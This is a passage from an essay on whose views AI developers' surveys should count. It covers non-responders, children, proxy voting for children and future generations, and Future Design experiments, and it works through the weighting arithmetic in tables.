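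Suppose 40% of the people invited to a survey don't respond, and a team fills in their answers with a simulation that is 17 points off in one direction. The final estimate is then wrong by 0.4 × 17 = 6.8 points.

Simulation is easier to defend when the model has data to work from, such as a respondent's answers to other questions. *LLMs as survey respondents* suggests using models this way to add answers to an existing dataset. This could shorten the questionnaire for people who take part, but it wouldn't add new people to the sample.

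A survey team could test how well simulation predicts the answers of hard-to-reach people by publishing simulated answers for its non-responders, then following up with a random sample of them. Comparing the simulated answers with the real ones would give the error for the people who eventually answered. Even 16 completed interviews would give the team some evidence about its non-responders that simulation alone could not.

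## Children and people not yet born

Survey teams can try again to reach adults who didn't respond, but most surveys about AI don't invite children, even though children can answer questions. Surveys can't reach people not yet born, although rules written now may shape the AI systems they grow up with.

Children are by far the largest group that an adults-only survey leaves out. *How many children under 5 worldwide?* (Liu, 2024) tabulates United Nations estimates and projections that put the number of people under 18 at 2.409 billion in 2025. That is 29% of the world's 8.2 billion people, more than the 24% who are offline.

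### How an adults-only frame shifts weight between countries

The share of children varies widely between countries. According to Chamie's *Population Age Structures of Countries* (2026), about 50 countries and territories have a median age of 21 or younger, and a similar number have a median age of 42 or older. In Chad, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Mali, Niger and Somalia, the median is 16 or younger, so more than half the population is too young for most surveys.

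An adults-only survey that weights countries by their adult populations therefore gives young countries less weight than their total populations would. Let cᵢ be the share of children in country i and c their share in the world. The country's weight changes by the factor

adults-only weight ÷ all-ages weight = (1 − cᵢ) ÷ (1 − c)

The shares for individual countries in the table are approximate.

| Country | Under 18 | Weight in an adults-only survey, relative to all ages |
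|---|---|---|
| DR Congo | 54% | 0.65 |
| Nigeria | 50% | 0.71 |
| Egypt | 40% | 0.85 |
| China | 20% | 1.13 |
| Japan | 14% | 1.22 |

Japan has about 123 million people and DR Congo about 110 million, but Japan has twice as many adults (106 million against 51 million). Suppose 68% of people in DR Congo and 40% in Japan want chatbots to discourage disrespect toward parents. Support across the two countries is then 53% when weighted by total population and 49% when weighted by adult population.

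Weighting by total population, as the World Values Survey does, restores the balance between countries, but it represents children well only if they agree with the adults around them.

In the United States, teenagers and adults often disagree. In *Give Young Adults the Vote*, Stephanopoulos compares two Pew polls in which 13- to 17-year-olds and adults answered the same questions. Seventy percent of the teenagers wanted the government to do more to solve problems, against an average of 51% across four generations of adults. The shares who said same-sex marriage is good for society were 48% and 31%. The gap on climate change was smaller, with 54% of teenagers and 47% of adults attributing it to human activity.

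Children make up about 22% of Americans. If younger children shared the teenagers' views on government, excluding all children would bias the result by about 4 points (0.22 × 19). That assumption makes little sense for toddlers. The polls also concern politics, so the gap on a rule for chatbots could be larger or smaller.

### Competence, consent and parental influence

The usual reason for excluding children is that they lack the intellectual and moral capacity to judge. This is plainly true of a two-year-old but much less true of a 16-year-old, and it also depends on the task. Many ten-year-olds could say whether a chatbot should pretend to be a person, but few could compare four long replies about tax law. Many adults would struggle with that too, yet survey teams don't test adults' competence before counting their answers. They screen out careless responses and simplify the questions,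 and they could do the same for children.

Consent is a more practical obstacle. Researchers generally need a parent's permission as well as the child's agreement. If 60% of parents give permission and 70% of their children then take part, the response rate is 42%. Parents who refuse may also differ from the rest, for example by being stricter about technology. Researchers can't skip permission, because it protects children from intrusive research, but they can report how many parents refused and ask those parents a question or two about their rules at home.

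A third objection is that children repeat what their parents think. The Pew comparison is evidence against a strong version of this, because teenagers who merely copied adults would not differ from them by 19 points. A weaker version is more plausible, since a child who answers with a parent in the room may hide how often they use a chatbot or what they discuss with it. Letting children answer privately helps, as it does with adults.

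Baum calls the exclusion of children arguably unfair in itself. He also thinks it could bias an AI's values. His example is that young people are more accepting of gay and transgender people, which could matter for a chatbot or for a robot that enforces proper behavior in public. But he says the consequences may be limited as long as parents have standing, because they invest heavily in their children's success.

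That reassurance is stronger for some rules than for others. Parents and children both benefit if a chatbot gives correct medical information. They may disagree about whether it should show parents what a 15-year-old has told it in confidence, and parents have their own interest in the answer.

### Surveys and assemblies of children

Pew surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025 and found that 64% used AI chatbots and 59% used ChatGPT. A Pew survey earlier that year had found that 34% of adults had ever used ChatGPT. Pew reached the teenagers through parents in a randomly recruited panel, so the frame leaves out teenagers whose parents don't answer surveys.

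Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit, commissioned a survey of 1,060 teenagers of the same ages in the spring of 2025. It asked about AI companions, meaning chatbots that people talk to as they would to a friend or a fictional character. Seventy-two percent had tried one, and about half used one at least a few times a month. Half also said they didn't trust the companions' information or advice, so developers can't infer trust from regular use.

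Surveys can also include younger children. In 2025 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, published a survey of 780 children aged 8 to 12 and their parents. About 22% of the children used generative AI, with 52% doing so in private schools and 18% in state schools. About 7% of British pupils attend private schools, so a survey that drew 20% of its sample from private schools would overstate use by about 4 percentage points (0.13 × 34).

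These surveys deal mostly with use and trust. Workshops have come closer to asking how AI should behave:

- UNICEF, the UN's agency for children, consulted nearly 250 adolescents in five countries for a 2021 report that accompanied its policy guidance on AI.
- The Turing Institute's researchers also worked with children in Scottish schools, and found that those who learned about AI's environmental costs often chose not to use it.
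- In February 2025, about 150 people aged 8 to 18 met in London for a Children's AI Summit, which produced a manifesto addressed to political leaders and developers.

The participants were recruited through schools and youth organizations, so these events, like UNDP's consultations, are most useful for finding out what to ask. For example, children raised energy use as a reason not to use a chatbot at all, a topic that rarely comes up in exercises with adults about chatbot behavior.

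### A lower age limit or a separate panel

The simplest way to include more children is to lower the minimum age. Gallup interviews people from 15, and Anthropic's Public Record survey started at 16. Some cities have also lowered the voting age to 16. Stephanopoulos lists five in Maryland, and Oakland, California, which did so for school board elections. Other writers want children to be able to vote from the age of six.

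Based on Liu's figures, a minimum age of 15 would include about 401 million people under 18, only a sixth of that age group. A minimum age of 10 would include 45% of them. No questionnaire will reach all children, because 644 million are under 5.

Lowering the minimum age also yields few young respondents. In a world sample of 1,000 people aged 15 or over, about 65 would be under 18, with a margin of error of 12 percentage points for their results. With a minimum age of 10, about 158 would be under 18, and the margin would be nearly 8 points. Either group could be counted in the total but would be too small to show whether young people disagree with adults.

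Separate panels for adults and children solve this problem. Suppose a team surveys 1,000 adults and 1,000 people aged 10 to 17, then weights the two groups to their shares of the population aged 10 or over (84% and 16%). By Kish's formula, the combined sample has an effective size of about 1,360, and each group's own result has a margin of error of only 3 percentage points. The team can also shorten the questions for the younger group and arrange for them to answer in private.

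Separate panels for children and adults often get different questionnaires, so researchers can't compare their answers. Stephanopoulos notes that surveys rarely ask children and adults the same questions. Including a few identical questions in both would be enough to measure the gap.

### Votes by proxy

Someone else has to answer for children who are too young to answer themselves. In 1986 the demographer Paul Demeny proposed that parents cast their children's votes until the children come of age, which is now called Demeny voting. He wanted to make politics more responsive to the young and to encourage births in countries with low birth rates. Bonatti and Lorenzetti (2022), in *Long-Term Economic Implications of Demeny Voting*, trace an earlier form of the idea to 1848, when the Italian philosopher Antonio Rosmini drafted a constitution that let men vote on behalf of their children and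 wives. Germany's parliament has debated proxy voting for children.

In a survey, Demeny voting would mean giving parents extra weight. Stephanopoulos argues that this would correct only part of the bias, because American parents are on average considerably more conservative than their children. He would instead give children's votes to the youngest adults, whose political views are typically within a few points of teenagers'. If a neighborhood has 150 children and 100 eligible voters aged 18 to 29, each voter in that age group would cast 2.5 votes.

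An invented example shows how much the choice of proxy can matter. A country has 300 children, 300 parents, 150 young adults without children and 250 older adults. A proposed rule would require chatbots to let parents read their children's conversations. Support is 80% among parents, 40% among young adults and 65% among older adults. If asked, 30% of the children would support it.

| Who counts | Support | Effective sample size, if all 700 adults answer |
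|---|---|---|
| Adults only | 66% | 700 |
| Parents also answer for children | 70% | 625 |
| Young adults also answer for children | 58% | 526 |
| Everyone, including children | 55% | – |

Here parental proxies move the result further from what the whole population wants, because they give the children's weight to the people who disagree with the children most. On a rule about the quality of homework help, parents might be better proxies than young adults, who have less reason to care. The calculation also assumes that parents give the same answer for their children as for themselves. Some evidence from Japan suggests that people sometimes choose differently when they vote for a child, though the difference seems modest.

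Young adults are also imperfect proxies for children. They resemble teenagers more than they resemble six-year-olds, and although they were similar to American teenagers in one period, they may not be similar to teenagers in Nigeria or answer a question about AI the same way teenagers would. A child panel could check this for the ages it covers. A team with such a panel would need proxies only for children younger than those it covers.

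### The case for counting people not yet born

Parents give children some protection, but people not yet born have much less. Baum cites research showing that people tend to value future events and generations less than the present. An AI that learns from living people will probably learn this preference too. He concludes that the AI will likely give future generations little weight unless its designers grant them standing at the outset. In his self-driving car example, later generations would have to live with the pollution.

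The number of people not yet born could be immense, since Earth should stay habitable for a few billion years. Baum warns that counting only the present generation could lead to "an extreme intergenerational injustice".

One reply is that nobody owes a vote to people who don't exist, though a rule that gives future people no vote can still take their welfare into account, just as a court can protect a baby who has no say in the case. Baum quotes the economist Stephen Marglin, who considered it axiomatic that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members. In his 2024 paper, Baum lists standing for all who currently exist as one ethically defensible rule among several.

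The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody knows what future people will value, and their values depend partly on decisions made now. Suppose a developer has to choose between a chatbot that readily argues with its users and one that defers to them. People who grow up with the first may come to like being challenged, while people who grow up with the second may find it rude. Each future population would approve of the chatbot it got, so the developer can't use that approval to decide which to build.

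Present decisions also affect who will exist. Baum notes that governments have tried to change the size of particular groups by encouraging births and, in many countries, by forced sterilization. If future people counted in advance, a government could gain influence over an AI by planning for a larger population.

The makeup of the present population also reflects past atrocities. Baum observes that genocide greatly reduced the number of Indigenous people, who tend to place more value on nonhuman life and on future generations. Without that genocide, a survey of people alive today might show more support for protecting the future. Weighting can't correct for this, because no census includes the people who would have been alive.

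### When they would outnumber the living

Even if the opinions of future people were known, they would soon outweigh everyone else's if each person counted equally. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, report 132 million births in 2025. The UN projects around 135 million births a year for the next two decades, then a slow decline.

If annual births fall steadily from 135 million in 2045 to 110 million in 2100, then in about 2089 the number of people born after 2025 will pass the 8.2 billion alive in 2025. They will become a majority of the living population much sooner. Chamie gives a projected median age of about 36 for 2050, and it should reach about 38 in the early 2060s, when half the world's people will have been born after 2025.

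The table shows how this affects a survey in which 70% of living people approve of a rule. Future people's approval could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, as could that of non-responders in an ordinary survey.

| Count everyone born up to | Future people | Their share of the weight | Approval among everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2045 | 2.7 billion | 25% | 53% to 77% |
| 2065 | 5.3 billion | 39% | 42% to 82% |
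| 2089 | 8.2 billion | 50% | 35% to 85% |
| 2100 | 9.4 billion | 54% | 33% to 86% |
| 1,000 years from now, at 100 million births a year | 100 billion | 92% | 5% to 98% |

Once the cut-off passes about 2050, a 70% majority of the living no longer guarantees a majority of everyone counted, including people not yet born. If the cut-off is 1,000 years from now, a survey of the living provides almost no evidence about the total. The choice of cut-off therefore determines how much the survey matters, and no year is an obvious choice.

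A survey team could avoid a cut-off year by giving people less weight the later they are born. If each year's births count for a fraction d less than the previous year's, and births stay at 135 million a year, future people's total weight is about 135 million ÷ d. At a rate of 3% a year, future people get 35% of the combined weight of living and future people, and at 1% they get 62%. The two groups have equal weight at about 1.6%. The choice of rate is also arbitrary, and it implies that a person born in 2100 matters less because they were born later.

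The projections are uncertain, and the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) lists the number of births as one of the main sources of uncertainty. It projects about 700 million fewer people in 2100 than the UN had projected a decade earlier. Each revision would change the weights even if no one's opinion had changed.

A more modest option is to survey living people and weight their countries by projected population. The UN projects that China's share of the world's population will fall from 17% in 2024 to 6% in 2100, while sub-Saharan Africa's will rise from 15% to 33%. This method at least uses real answers, but it assumes that Nigerians in 2100 will think like Nigerians now, which is doubtful.

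### Experiments with stand-ins for the future

The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues have tried giving future people a representative instead of a weight, in a program they call Future Design. In its best-known method, some participants act as an "imaginary future generation", picturing themselves living decades from now and arguing for the people of that time.

In a 2017 experiment by Saijo's team, groups of three chose how to divide money between themselves and later groups. They could take 3,600 yen, which cut what the next group could receive by 900 yen, or take 2,700 yen and leave the next group's options unchanged. The share of groups that took 2,700 yen was 28% when no one represented future generations and 60% when one of the three members had to speak for them.

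The team has also used the method outside the laboratory. In 2015 the town of Yahaba, in northern Japan, had small groups of residents plan for 2060. Those who spoke as residents of 2060 tended to favor more difficult, longer-term projects than those who spoke for themselves.

Results for extra votes are less consistent. *Hearing the voice of future generations*, by Kamijo, Hizen and Saijo, reports the first experiment on Demeny voting, in which some participants cast an additional vote for the next generation. Bonatti and Lorenzetti describe the evidence as mixed on whether this changed how resources were divided.

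Kamijo, Hizen and colleagues (2018), in *Voting on behalf of a future generation*, later examined how extra votes affect the people who don't get one. They put students in groups of three, two representing the present generation and one the future generation. Only the two present-generation members voted. Under option A, all three received 500 yen. Under option B, the two voters received 600 yen each and the third person 300. Both options paid out 1,500 yen in total. A coin toss or similar draw broke any tie.

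The researchers compared three voting rules:

1. Each voter has one ballot.
2. One voter has two ballots, with no reason given.
3. One voter has two ballots, and everyone learns that the second is for the future generation. The voter may still use it for either option.

One theory is that people vote for a fair option partly to feel ethical, and do so more readily when it costs them little. When each voter has one ballot, switching from B to A changes the result half the time, so it costs the voter an average of 50 yen. Under the second rule, the other voter presumably casts both ballots the same way and always wins. A fair vote then costs nothing, so the theory predicts more fair votes.

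People with a single ballot were instead less likely to choose A under the second rule than when both voters had one ballot. Kamijo and colleagues suspect that the unequal power seemed unfair and made them more selfish. Explaining that the second ballot was for the future generation reduced this reaction, so an assembly that gives some members extra votes should explain why.

The experiment is a limited guide to how real proxies would behave. The "future generation" was a student in the same session, and Kamijo and colleagues say that such a design can't show how parents would vote for their children. In an ordinary survey, respondents don't usually know each other's weights, so the resentment wouldn't arise.

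All these experiments are limited because everybody in a money game knows that the next group wants more money. Participants who speak for that group need only be willing to give some up. A person who speaks for users in 2080 also has to guess whether they will want chatbots to act as friends, and playing the role doesn't provide that knowledge. The 2017 result is good evidence that a stand-in makes people more generous, but it isn't evidence of how accurately a stand-in would predict opinions.

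### Representing interests without inventing opinions

Baum calls this kind of substitution "measurement by proxy" and notes that it may be the only way to measure the values of people who don't exist. Proxies work better for interests than for opinions. A baby has an interest in not being poisoned but no opinion about food safety law. Future people will almost certainly want a livable planet, truthful records and the ability to change rules they dislike, but no one knows whether they will want chatbots to swear.

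A survey is the wrong instrument for the first kind of question, and no instrument exists for the second. If 1,000 adults say what they think people in 2100 would want, the result measures adults' guesses with a margin of error of 3 points, but the sample includes no one from 2100. Giving those answers the weight assigned to future generations would count the same adults twice.

Surveys can properly cover living people's views about the future. A developer could ask how much present convenience people would give up to reduce a risk to later generations, and report the answers as the respondents' own opinions. Children could answer a simple version of the question.

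An AI developer could appoint someone to represent the interests of children and people not yet born when it writes its rules. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who advises public bodies and reviews their decisions but can't overrule them. A similar adviser could concentrate on decisions that are hard to reverse and leave matters of tone to surveys. The adviser would still bring personal views to the job, and should have to give reasons that other people can dispute.

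Setting dates to review each rule would also help, because the population that can be surveyed keeps changing. About 675 million people are now between 13 and 17. If a developer adopts a rule this year and surveys adults about it again in five years, all of those teenagers who are still alive will be old enough to be included.
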